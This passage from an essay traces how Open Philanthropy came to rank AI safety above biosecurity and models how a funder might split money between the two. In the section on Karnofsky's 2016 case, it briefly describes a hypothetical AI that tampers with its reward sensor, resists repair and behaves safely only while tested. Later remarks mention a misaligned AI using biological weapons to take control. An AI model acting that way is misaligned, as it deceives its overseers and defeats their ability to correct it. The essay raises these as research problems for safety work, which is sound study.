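By then staff already considered AI important enough to fund. Their doubts came from events in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Afterward, many researchers signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and Musk pledged his $10 million to pay for such work. That was a large sum for a small field. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Machine Intelligence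 Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organizations in the field, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

The conference also completed a change in Karnofsky's views, which he described in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard the case for AI risk in 2007. For years he took the lack of support from recognized AI experts as a sign that they knew of strong counterarguments. In 2012 he thought he had found one himself, which was that future AI might be a tool that answers questions and leaves decisions to people, rather than an agent that pursues goals.

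Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks without having concrete reasons to dismiss them. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how people could lose control of advanced AI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a good deal of positive attention, and he saw no researcher use his argument about tools against it. He had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but after hearing reports from Puerto Rico, he concluded that they did not.

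The open letter was weak evidence for that conclusion. Karnofsky acknowledged that its wording was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories supported research on losing control of AI, their support was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without considering that problem, the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so. Since both readings favored the same conclusion, the letter could do little to test it.

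The search for counterarguments was a better test because it could have turned up a convincing reason not to prepare. Open Philanthropy contacted senior computer scientists, sent two people to the conference and reviewed an online debate about Bostrom's book. Staff judged that nobody had given such a reason, but they were also choosing the cause, so their judgment was not independent.

As Karnofsky became convinced of AI's importance, he started to worry that he was too late. The same events might have persuaded other donors, leaving the field with plenty of money. That is why AI was in the second group in March 2015 despite its high importance.

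### The Future of Life Institute grant

The Future of Life Institute soon invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of Musk's donation. The competition provided a way to check whether the field needed more money, and around 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

The final grant suggests that the funding shortage was smaller than the applicants' total requests implied. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, about 1 percent of what applicants had requested, and said this was enough to fund all the remaining proposals that the review panel considered strongest. Its staff had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's summary had led them to expect. The competition was good evidence that academics were interested in AI safety, but much weaker evidence that the field could use large sums right away.

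The rules of the competition may have hidden some of the demand. The organizers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so applicants had a reason to ask for less. Some researchers from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps partly because the grants were too small to justify the effort of applying.

Open Philanthropy's money also made it easier for the institute to support short projects. The institute had to spend Musk's $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, so funding projects that lasted only one or two years would have left some of the later years' money unused. Lempel also helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

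Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cutoff before Open Philanthropy added its money. After a year, six of them seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded anyway if the institute had cut other projects' budgets. Lempel believed that taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth his time.

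In September 2015, soon after making its AI grant, GiveWell raised AI's priority. Its two main goals for catastrophic risks over the next six months were to investigate AI further and to find a biosecurity specialist, a search that the AI grant had slowed. In March, staff had thought the AI field too thin to need a specialist as well. They changed their minds as they saw interest and projects growing quickly, so they hired a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field. Dewey had helped the Future of Life Institute run its competition and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI.

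### Karnofsky's case for AI in 2016

Karnofsky published the argument for going further in May 2016. It began with a forecast about transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined as AI that causes a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Examples included a system that could do most of the work people were paid for in 2016, at a similar cost, and one that could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology of that importance.

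Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would give at least 1 percent. He wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority.

Surveys of AI researchers supported the same view, but Karnofsky gave them little weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. Recent progress impressed him more. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate on a major image recognition test fell from 28.2 percent to 3.6 percent, lower than a trained person's 5.1 percent. In March 2016, the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Both successes used deep learning,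 a general method for finding patterns in data, which suggested that a few broad advances might be enough for AI to match people at many tasks.

Holden Karnofsky based his forecast mainly on the views of a small group of researchers, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the important mental abilities that AI still lacked. The list did not look especially long, and some of the problems seemed likely to share solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's views implied at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

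Karnofsky acknowledged that this evidence was weak. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, all early in their careers, and they were not a representative sample of the field. To get outside opinions, he and his colleagues requested 35 conversations with other AI researchers and had 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk, and most who did talk had not thought about the risks for long. The conversations might have exposed an obvious mistake, but they were not enough to confirm a 10 percent forecast.

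Alongside the forecast, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged the cause by the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

Karnofsky called AI an outlier in importance because people might misuse it to gain enormous power, or a system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, so his argument depended on the size of the stakes. For example, if a cause has only a 10 percent chance of mattering within 20 years, its stakes must be more than ten times higher than those of a cause that is certain to matter for it to have the greater expected value over that period, all else being equal. Karnofsky believed that AI easily passed this kind of test against the US policy causes that Open Philanthropy had considered.

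He did not make the same comparison with engineered pandemics, but he wrote that he couldn't think of another development as likely to be so transformative on a similar timescale, with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes. That implies he ranked AI higher, though he did not respond in detail to the view that biotechnology might be just as dangerous.

The case that AI risk was neglected was harder to make than a year earlier, because more money had arrived. OpenAI had started with $1 billion in pledges, and Musk was now focusing mainly on it in this area. Karnofsky still considered the cause highly neglected because he counted only work dedicated to reducing the risks, and there was little of it compared with the number of open technical questions. He also knew of no other private funder on a scale similar to Musk's. He admitted that AI laboratories might eventually cover everything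 Open Philanthropy wanted to support.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt about AI safety. He worried that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that researchers might build it with methods so different that safety work done in 2016 would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection, since current methods were more likely to matter if AI arrived soon. Karnofsky had also learned of problems that researchers could already study. For example, a system trained to earn as much reward as possible might learn to tamper with the sensor that measures its reward, and then try to stop people from repairing it. The system could appear safe during testing and do this only after gaining more knowledge and more access to the outside world.

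He also thought funding could help even if the first projects failed, because it would bring more people with technical skills into the field. He considered a 20-year horizon urgent for a philanthropist because building a field takes years. But he had many reservations. He worried that publicity could encourage exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation, and that his advisers and the effective altruism community had become an "echo chamber".

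### A bet of staff time

The decision to prioritize AI was mainly about people. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published on April 29, 2016, Karnofsky made AI a major priority but set no target for AI grants, while he hoped to recommend at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform, and farm animal welfare.

Dewey worked on AI full-time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior generalist, also gave it much of their time. Karnofsky expected this to leave them less time for choosing new causes and improving how Open Philanthropy compared grants. Biosecurity got one full-time program officer, Yassif, who started mid-year.

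Open Philanthropy had more money than staff time, so Karnofsky usually preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate quickly. He saw few of these in AI, but made an exception because he thought a year of senior attention would help staff find or create better opportunities later.

The 2016 results matched the plan. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported about $11 million in recommended AI grants and a little over $21 million in recommended biosecurity grants. Biosecurity's total was therefore almost twice AI's in AI's first year as a major priority. The $16 million grant for the Johns Hopkins center explains the difference. Open Philanthropy awarded it in 2017, and counting it in that year would leave biosecurity with only about $5 million in 2016.

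The plan also seems to have disrupted other work less than Karnofsky feared. He reported that the extra work on AI had not forced staff to cut or suspend any other top priority. But he was judging his own decision, and it is hard to know what senior staff would have done for biosecurity or another cause with that time.

Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his shift from skeptic to advocate was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. He considered this appropriate because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a lot of weight to individual leaders' judgment. If Berger had made the decision based on his 2014 views, AI might well have stayed in third place.

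### Which premises changed

The table compares the case for biosecurity with the case for AI before and after the change.

| Premise | Biosecurity, March 2015 | AI, March 2015 | AI, spring 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | The most threatening risk, except possibly AI | Highly important | An outlier |
| Timing | Natural outbreaks now, engineered ones increasingly | Some time in the next century | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
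| Other funders | Large government budgets, little philanthropy | Musk's $10M, with unclear effects | No other private funder on Musk's scale |
| State of the field | Large and complex | Thin | Growing, with few shovel-ready grants |
| Staff needed | A full-time specialist | Generalists | A specialist and two senior generalists |

Staff's assessment of AI's importance changed the least. They already suspected in March 2015 that AI might be a greater threat than biological risks, so the later argument that AI was an outlier strengthened a view they mostly held.

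Interest in AI safety changed the most, and this change is the best supported by evidence. Hundreds of researchers applied to the 2015 competition, and most of those Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 were generally supportive. Staff also became more confident that the field had room for their money, but the evidence for this was mixed. The 2015 competition had needed only about $1.2 million more, and a year later Karnofsky still wasn't sure he would find large grants to make, though he had a reason to expect more opportunities in the future.

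His view of AI timelines changed during 2015 and greatly affected the ranking, even though it had the least public evidence behind it. He wrote that his forecast relied on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect his post to convince readers of it.

The reasons for funding biosecurity did not get weaker. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Blue Ribbon biodefense panel in 2016, staff gave nearly the same reasons as before: large risks, feasible ways to prepare, little philanthropic spending and large government budgets. They also repeated the warning that Ebola might attract other funders.

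### The premises in late 2026

Karnofsky's forecast runs until 2036, but so far it looks too cautious, if anything, because AI has advanced very quickly since he made it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger from AI in 2026 than in 2023. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how powerful AI appears, but he has held similar views since he advised Karnofsky a decade ago.

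The old doubt about whether AI safety had enough useful work to fund has mostly gone away. In 2015, a competition gave about $7 million to 37 projects. A decade later, Coefficient Giving's request for technical proposals led to more than 200 grants worth $157 million. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, now sees many practical projects that nobody has taken up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The number of grants shows that researchers can use the money, but it doesn't measure how much their work reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

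COVID-19 confirmed that natural outbreaks were a serious near-term threat and that governments were poorly prepared. It killed millions of people, but a much smaller share of humanity than the 1918 flu, so it did not test the claim that engineered pathogens could be far worse. Staff were also right to doubt that other funders would soon pay for most of the promising work. More than a decade later, Coefficient Giving still found over $150 million in biosecurity grants to make in about eight months.

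Hiring a specialist worked, but it made the biosecurity program depend on one person. Yassif recommended and managed $40 million in grants at Open Philanthropy, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. In 2018 the program made few grants while it waited for a new officer. AI had several senior people working on it from the beginning, so losing any one of them would have disrupted it less.

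The two causes are harder to rank separately than they were in 2015. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team decided to spend faster, partly because it believed AI was making biological threats more urgent. Part of the case for biosecurity now depends on the expectation that AI will progress rapidly, and the same expectation helped AI overtake biosecurity in 2016.

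## Whether the smaller risk should get the smaller budget

Since AI overtook biosecurity in Open Philanthropy's rankings, several of its staff have said publicly that AI is the bigger danger. The right budget for each cause depends on the size of the risk, how much a dollar can achieve there, and how much other people already spend on it. Biosecurity may have an advantage on the last two, so it should not necessarily get less money.

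### Four meanings of "second priority"

Calling biosecurity a second priority can mean that its estimated risk is lower, that it receives less money, that senior staff give it less attention, or that an additional dollar does less good there. Each of these can be true without the others, though people often treat them as the same claim.

Funding has not always matched the attention Open Philanthropy's staff gave each cause or their view of the risks. In 2016 senior staff gave AI far more of their attention but recommended almost twice as much money for biosecurity. In 2019, on one count, donors across effective altruism gave the two causes nearly equal amounts, although Open Philanthropy staff already considered AI the larger risk. Attention is also a poor guide to how staff judged the risks, since Karnofsky put senior people on AI partly because it had few grants ready to fund.

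Even if the smaller risk should get the smaller budget, the next dollar may do more good there. Suppose AI carries ten times as much risk as biology, but AI safety already has 20 times as much money as biosecurity, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already there. The next dollar would then do twice as much good in biosecurity. A funder trying to do the most good would move money from AI safety to biosecurity until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Biosecurity would still have only a tenth of AI safety's budget.

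### The risk estimates

The best-known estimates of these risks come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential. Ord restated his figures in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024).

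Ord did not change these figures in 2024. On pandemics, he thought that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions and that language models could help people make pathogens, but that vaccine development had become much faster. On AI, he thought that governments had started to pay attention while companies had started to race each other. He called the overall change "mixed" for both risks.

Ord's estimates are rough. He rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* he told readers to take them as orders of magnitude. If his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics could each be three times too high or too low, AI could be anything from 27 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics to a third as dangerous.

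Ajeya Cotra (2025), who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, gave a wider gap in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, putting existential risk at roughly 20–30 percent from AI and 1–3 percent from biology. Her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that there was a 1–3 percent chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival. Cotra was largely deferring to him on the biological figure, so the two count as one estimate.

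When a reader asked what the biological figure covered, Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to design worse pathogens and then releasing them, deliberately or by accident. If a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, used biological weapons to take control, she counted that under AI instead. She also said the figure took into account Snyder-Beattie's belief that AI far more capable than people could arrive fairly soon. Ord's figures cover a whole century, so the two sets of estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

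Snyder-Beattie argued that biology was probably within an order of magnitude of AI in importance. By his own numbers, that is true only at the top of his range for biology, where the 30 percent risk from AI is ten times the 3 percent risk from biology. If the risk from biology is 1 percent, the risk from AI is 30 times as large.

### From a risk to a budget

The argument that biosecurity should have the smaller budget needs several premises besides the risk estimates:

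1. AI is more likely than biology to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Preventing either catastrophe would be equally valuable.
3. The same percentage increase in spending removes the same fraction of each risk.
4. Other people's spending does not change the comparison.
5. The risks are separate, so work on one does not reduce the other.
6. A funder should divide its money so that the next dollar does equal good in each cause.

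A simple model turns these premises into a percentage. Call AI's budget x₁ and biosecurity's budget x₂, and let them add up to a fixed total, B. Each cause has a weight, w₁ or w₂, which is its risk multiplied by its tractability. Tractability here means the fraction of the risk that doubling the budget would remove. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. The funder then chooses the budgets that maximize:

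w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = B

The next dollar is worth w₁/x₁ in AI safety and w₂/x₂ in biosecurity. If one of these is higher, the funder can do more good by moving a dollar to that cause. The best split is therefore the one that makes them equal, which gives each cause a share of the money equal to its share of the weights:

x₂/B = w₂/(w₁ + w₂)

The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are 25 percent for AI and 2 percent for biology. If the two fields are equally tractable, biosecurity gets 2/27 of the money, or about 7 percent. If biosecurity is five times as tractable, its weight rises from 2 to 10 and its share to 10/35, or about 29 percent.

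Between 2015 and 2025, Open Philanthropy gave about $855 million to AI safety and $260 million to biosecurity, so biosecurity received 23 percent of the combined total. The table shows how much more tractable biosecurity would have to be to justify that split.

| Risk estimates (AI, biology) | Biosecurity's share, equal tractability | Share if biosecurity is five times as tractable | Tractability ratio that justifies 23% |
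|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10%, 3.3% | 25% | 63% | 0.9 |
| Cotra, midpoints: 25%, 2% | 7% | 29% | 3.8 |
| Cotra, closest together: 20%, 3% | 13% | 43% | 2.0 |
| Cotra, furthest apart: 30%, 1% | 3% | 14% | 9.1 |

With Ord's estimates, the model implies almost exactly the actual split if the two causes are equally tractable. That doesn't mean Open Philanthropy used his estimates to set its budgets. With Cotra's midpoints, the model matches the actual split only if biosecurity is nearly four times as tractable as AI safety, or about 6.5 times using the lower, incomplete totals of $543 million and $283 million. For the 2024 and 2025 grants alone, the required ratio is only about 2.3, because biosecurity's share was smaller in those years.

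The results also depend heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the value of the next dollar fell with the square of the budget, extra money for AI would lose value faster, and biosecurity would get 22 percent at Cotra's midpoints even with equal tractability. If returns grew with the square root of the budget, that value would fall more slowly, and biosecurity would get less than 1 percent. Nobody can observe how much catastrophic risk a dollar removes, so there is little evidence for choosing among these curves.

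### Whether biosecurity is easier to improve

In her 2017 talk, Zabel said she thought biological threats posed a smaller risk to the long-term future than AI, and that biosecurity work had less potential upside. Well-designed AI could greatly improve people's lives, whereas the best result in biosecurity is that nothing happens. That difference is a reason to doubt the premise that success in the two causes is equally valuable, and to favor AI.

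Her other points mostly concern tractability. A few laboratories held most of the important AI capabilities in 2017, while she could imagine millions of people eventually being able to cause serious biological harm. Such a large number would make it harder to prevent an attack by persuading or regulating everyone who could carry one out. But defenders can develop countermeasures without an attacker's cooperation, whereas reducing the danger from AI often falls to the people creating it.

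Zabel also thought a lot of easy progress could be made in biosecurity. Money had been scarce for so long that many people had left the field, and much of the work involved gathering and analyzing existing information, which depended less on brilliant new ideas. She warned that her views were preliminary, and she did not estimate how much more tractable biosecurity was.

Eight years later, Snyder-Beattie had a more specific plan that combined protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and medical countermeasures. He admitted that attackers can have a huge cost advantage. The US government spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the September 11 attacks, thousands of times his rough estimate of the cost of making the virus. But a pathogen cannot get through a good physical barrier. He showed 80,000 Hours a reusable respirator that filters out 99 percent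 of particles, works for six months without new filters and lasts 20 years in storage.

According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team believed the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Halving a 2 percent risk removes one percentage point, as much as cutting a 25 percent AI risk by 4 percent. So biosecurity would be the better investment if the whole plan cost less than reducing AI risk by 4 percent. Snyder-Beattie had an incentive to believe in his own plan, and parts of it were still at an early stage. His team had not yet decided whether to go ahead with protective equipment on a large scale.

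### When other people are already spending

The model so far treats one funder's money as all the money there is. Suppose other people already spend y₁ on AI safety and y₂ on biosecurity. The funder should work out the best split of everyone's money together, then subtract what others have already provided. If s is biosecurity's share of the weights, the funder should give it:

x₂ = s(B + y₁ + y₂) − y₂

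Biosecurity gets nothing if the answer is negative and everything if it is more than B. The next table applies this formula to the $416 million that Open Philanthropy committed to the two causes in 2025, using Cotra's midpoints. The amounts for other funders are illustrations, except for the $560 million, which is an upper limit on what the US government spent in 2012 on programs devoted only to civilian biosecurity.

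| Others' AI safety spending | Others' biosecurity spending | Biosecurity's share of the $416M, equal tractability | Share if biosecurity is five times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 7% | 29% |
| $100M | $0 | 9% | 35% |
| $100M | $50M | 0% | 27% |
| $100M | $560M | 0% | 0% |
| $1B | $0 | 25% | 97% |

The actual share in 2025 was 16 percent. The model can make that look far too high or far too low, depending on whose spending we count.

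A funder who counts the government's programs should leave biosecurity to the government, even if the field is five times as tractable as AI safety. But Zabel said most of the field was working on much smaller risks, and Snyder-Beattie thought fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. If only their work counts, biosecurity spending from other sources is close to zero.

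If the safety work that AI companies fund counts as a substitute for philanthropy, a donor has much less reason to give to AI safety, but very little of it should count if companies mostly fund work that helps them sell products. The model also treats government and Open Philanthropy dollars as equally useful, though Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity partly because it hoped to improve how governments spent their money.

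### Cotra's advice to move people

In October 2025, Cotra concluded that many generalists, people good at running projects, analyzing problems and getting things done, should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She wrote that AI was "a lot more important overall," but that biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could reduce the risk substantially. She found such work much harder to come by in AI outside technical research.

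We can apply the same model to this advice by counting people instead of dollars. If about 100 people work on the worst biological risks and the two fields are equally tractable, the AI field would need more than 1,250 people before the next person did more good in biosecurity. If biosecurity is five times as tractable, the threshold falls to 250. MATS alone trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year, so the AI field has probably passed 250. Her advice is therefore quite plausible if she is right about tractability, but more doubtful if the fields are equally tractable.

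Cotra said biosecurity was not her area and she had not thought deeply about it. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, agreed that generalists should consider the field but said he had not thought about it much either. Their support adds little independent evidence to the case made by Snyder-Beattie, who was recruiting at the time.

The reader who asked about Cotra's biological figure also objected that comparing the chances of catastrophe leaves out other reasons to work on AI, such as making a future with advanced AI go especially well. Cotra agreed that this was a good reason for people who care about those goals and are suited to the work. But she thought the vast majority of generalists in AI were trying to prevent takeovers or misuse, which she considered fairly comparable to preventing a biological catastrophe.

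Her advice was about careers, not directly about where money should go. An organization without a leader may have no good use for another million dollars, but it may need a much bigger budget once somebody takes the job, so moving people can come before moving money.

### Why worldview buckets did not protect biosecurity

In 2018, Open Philanthropy considered using a single formula to divide money among all its causes and decided against it. Such a formula would depend almost entirely on a few moral judgments. For example, farm animal welfare could get nearly all the money if a chicken's experience counts for even 1 percent as much as a person's, and would get none if it counts for nothing. The value of preventing extinction is just as uncertain, because it depends on whether we count only people alive today or also the enormous number who might live later.

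Open Philanthropy staff proposed dividing the capital into worldview buckets, each based on one set of values. Grants from a long-term bucket would be judged by how much they improved civilization's prospects, while other buckets would focus on helping people or animals sooner. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend putting at least 50 percent of its available capital into the long-term buckets combined. It planned to put around 10 percent into "straightforward charity," which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision.

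Suppose there is $1 billion to divide, with $500 million for long-term causes and $100 million for straightforward charity. If staff decide that AI grants are much better than they had thought, they can move money from biosecurity to AI within the $500 million, but they can't take any of the $100 million without changing the original split. The policy therefore protects global health funding from being moved to AI, while biosecurity has to compete with AI for the same money.

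Open Philanthropy put AI and biosecurity in the same bucket, which makes sense if the buckets are meant to handle disagreements about values. Someone who cares about the long-term future can compare the two causes on the same scale, however uncertain the numbers are. But Open Philanthropy's definition of a worldview also covered disagreements about method, such as how far to trust speculative arguments. A donor who trusted arguments about pathogens more than arguments about AI could have made biosecurity a separate bucket for that reason.

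Biosecurity had some indirect protection. Open Philanthropy expected to spend at least $50 million a year on scientific research and another $50 million on policy, partly to build expertise in making such grants. Some of the research was already aimed at pandemics. Staff also wanted to keep budgets stable and to spread large cuts over several years. A biosecurity project that would save enough lives in the near future could also qualify for money from another bucket.

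For a time, staff even used biosecurity as the benchmark for the long-term bucket. In 2018 they looked for a project that could absorb almost unlimited money, to compare with other long-term grants. They chose research to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments in a pandemic, which they thought could use more than $10 billion. They estimated, very roughly, that this would cost $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. At that rate, $10 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. Staff expected most of their long-term grants to do better. Biosecurity could therefore be a strong cause with excellent grants and still be where the bucket's least valuable dollar would go.

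### Doubts about the biological estimates

In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that Ord gave far too little support for his 1 in 30 estimate. He also thought the range leading effective altruists usually give, about 1 to 3.3 percent by 2100, was too high. If he is right, the calculations above give biosecurity too much money.

Thorstad responded to each piece of Ord's evidence. Ord had discussed escapes from high-security laboratories and experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Thorstad replied that a thousand-page report for the US government on such experiments modeled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. Ord had described the Soviet weapons program, which employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad cited an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He also argued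 that examples of violent groups show only that some people want to cause mass death, and that Ord needed to show they could destroy or permanently disable civilization.

One reply is that past programs tell us little about future technology. One of Thorstad's readers pointed out that amateur biology could be much more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet. The reply is fair, but it could be used to defend almost any prediction about the distant future, so it can't support a specific number such as 1 in 30.

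When Thorstad repeated his doubts under Cotra's post, Snyder-Beattie gave a more concrete example, mirror bacteria, which the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize. He told 80,000 Hours that a release would have more than a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic, though probably not more than 80 percent. But he thought the risk had fallen sharply since scientists started warning against creating these organisms, and his estimate of the chance that they would cause extinction dropped from 1–2 percent to perhaps 0.25 percent by 2025. At that level, his best example accounts for at most a quarter of his total estimate for biology.

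Snyder-Beattie has also published lower figures himself. He and Piers Millett made several estimates of extinction risk from biotechnology, and Thorstad noted that many were orders of magnitude below the usual range. In their paper's abstract, which Thorstad quoted in another essay, they nevertheless concluded that reducing extinction risk could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

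Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argued that people who calculate that value overlook other threats to humanity, assume that reducing risk over many centuries is as easy as reducing it over a short period, and ignore how populations change. These objections weaken the case for spending on existential risk in general, so they bear more on how much to spend than on how to divide the money between AI safety and biosecurity.

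Doubts about the estimates change the split only if they apply more to one cause than to the other. If the true biological risk is a tenth of Cotra's midpoint and her AI figure is right, biosecurity's share falls from 7 percent to less than 1 percent. If both risks are a tenth as large, the share stays at 7 percent. Fodor (2020) argued that Ord had dramatically overestimated both risks. Someone who agrees with Fodor has a reason to give less to both causes but no particular reason to prefer AI.

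Such a skeptic might still fund biosecurity for other reasons. Snyder-Beattie cited a Center for Global Development estimate that there is about a 50 percent chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Cleaner indoor air would help in such a pandemic and, as Ord pointed out, would reduce colds and flu in the meantime.

### When one risk feeds the other

The model's weights also treat AI and biology as separate risks, which is clearly too simple because AI could help people make biological weapons. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which receives biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted that the direst warnings rested on limited evidence and that informed people still disagreed about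 how worried to be.

An AI system trying to take control could also use biological weapons. Cotra recognized that defenses against pathogens would help in that case, so her comparison was somewhat unfair to biosecurity. She did not think this made a huge difference, because biological weapons are only one of several ways an AI might take over.

A modest overlap between the two risks can greatly increase the smaller cause's share of the budget. Suppose a tenth of the 25 percent AI risk involves biological weapons, and biosecurity work reduces that part as effectively as it reduces other biological risks. Biosecurity's weight then rises from 2 to 4.5 and its share from 7 percent to 15 percent, about the share it received in 2024 and 2025. Overlap in the other direction matters much less. If AI safety work also addresses half of the 2 percent biological risk, AI's weight rises only from 25 to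 26.

Other connections between the two risks favor spending on AI. Preventing a biological catastrophe does less for the long-term future if AI causes a catastrophe anyway. With a 25 percent risk from AI, humanity has only a 75 percent chance of getting the full benefit. Multiplying each risk's weight by the chance of surviving the other lowers biosecurity's share from about 7 percent to 6 percent.

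An extremely capable, well-aligned AI might also reduce biological risk later, by stopping dangerous research or developing powerful countermeasures. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* considers this possibility, but argues that AI would first speed up the research needed to make worse pathogens, and could eliminate the danger only by taking control of the world. If that is right, solving AI alignment would not remove the need for biosecurity in the years before such a system existed.

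### How fast biosecurity can spend well

A field may deserve a larger budget than it can use in a given year. When Snyder-Beattie described his plan in 2025, the project on protective equipment had about three full-time people, and the early detection effort had 10 to 12. Nobody was working full-time on supplying and distributing glycol vapors, which can kill pathogens in indoor air, or on improvising air filters. He told 80,000 Hours that he often knew of only one person who could do a particular job.

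If biosecurity were five times as tractable as AI safety and there were no other funders, it would have received about $119 million of the 2025 money under the model, compared with the $65 million it did receive. If the field could not have used the other $54 million well, a funder should have given that money to AI safety or saved it. That limited capacity would be a reason to hire more people and start more organizations in biosecurity, not to plan for a permanently smaller budget.

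Funders can spend large sums on equipment without a comparable increase in staff. Snyder-Beattie suggested that a philanthropist might be able to protect all of Norway for about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person. The figure was offhand, and someone would still have to choose a design, manufacture it and work out how to deliver it. In 2025 most of his budget was still going to prevention, including screening DNA orders and limiting what AI models reveal. He thought some defensive strategies could absorb a lot more money, ideally from several donors.

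The program then committed more than twice as much in roughly the first eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so the field could probably use more money than the 2025 budget provided. It will take longer to learn whether the new money was as productive as the old, since many of the projects need people to run them before they can start.

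## The other funders, and how far each field depends on one donor

Other longtermist funders also give much more to AI safety than to biosecurity. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about eleven times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, compared with a ratio of roughly five to one at Open Philanthropy. These funders determine how much of each field would survive if its largest donor left.

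Counts of longtermist funding often leave out the other funders. The long-term risk figures in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), for example, cover only Open Philanthropy's grants.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Funding rounds at Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund have grown from $2 million in late 2019 to $63 million in 2026. The table adds up the rounds listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with later totals from its 2025 results and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

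| Year | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0M | One round |
| 2020 | $5.4M | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4M | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Two rounds, with $9.6M organized by Lightspeed Grants, a separate program |
| 2024 | $24.0M | A general round, and $4.1M for hardware-level controls on AI |
| 2025 | $34.3M | One round, with about $9.7M conditional on other donations |
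| 2026 | $63.1M | The main round only |

The fund's yearly chart shows $41 million for 2024, so about $17 million probably went through other routes that year. One of them is a committee that chooses grants without taking applications.

The rounds have no separate budget for biosecurity, so the split between causes results from the judgments of the recommenders and Tallinn. Each recommender describes how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do. Software then simulates how the recommenders would spend different sums, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each of them.

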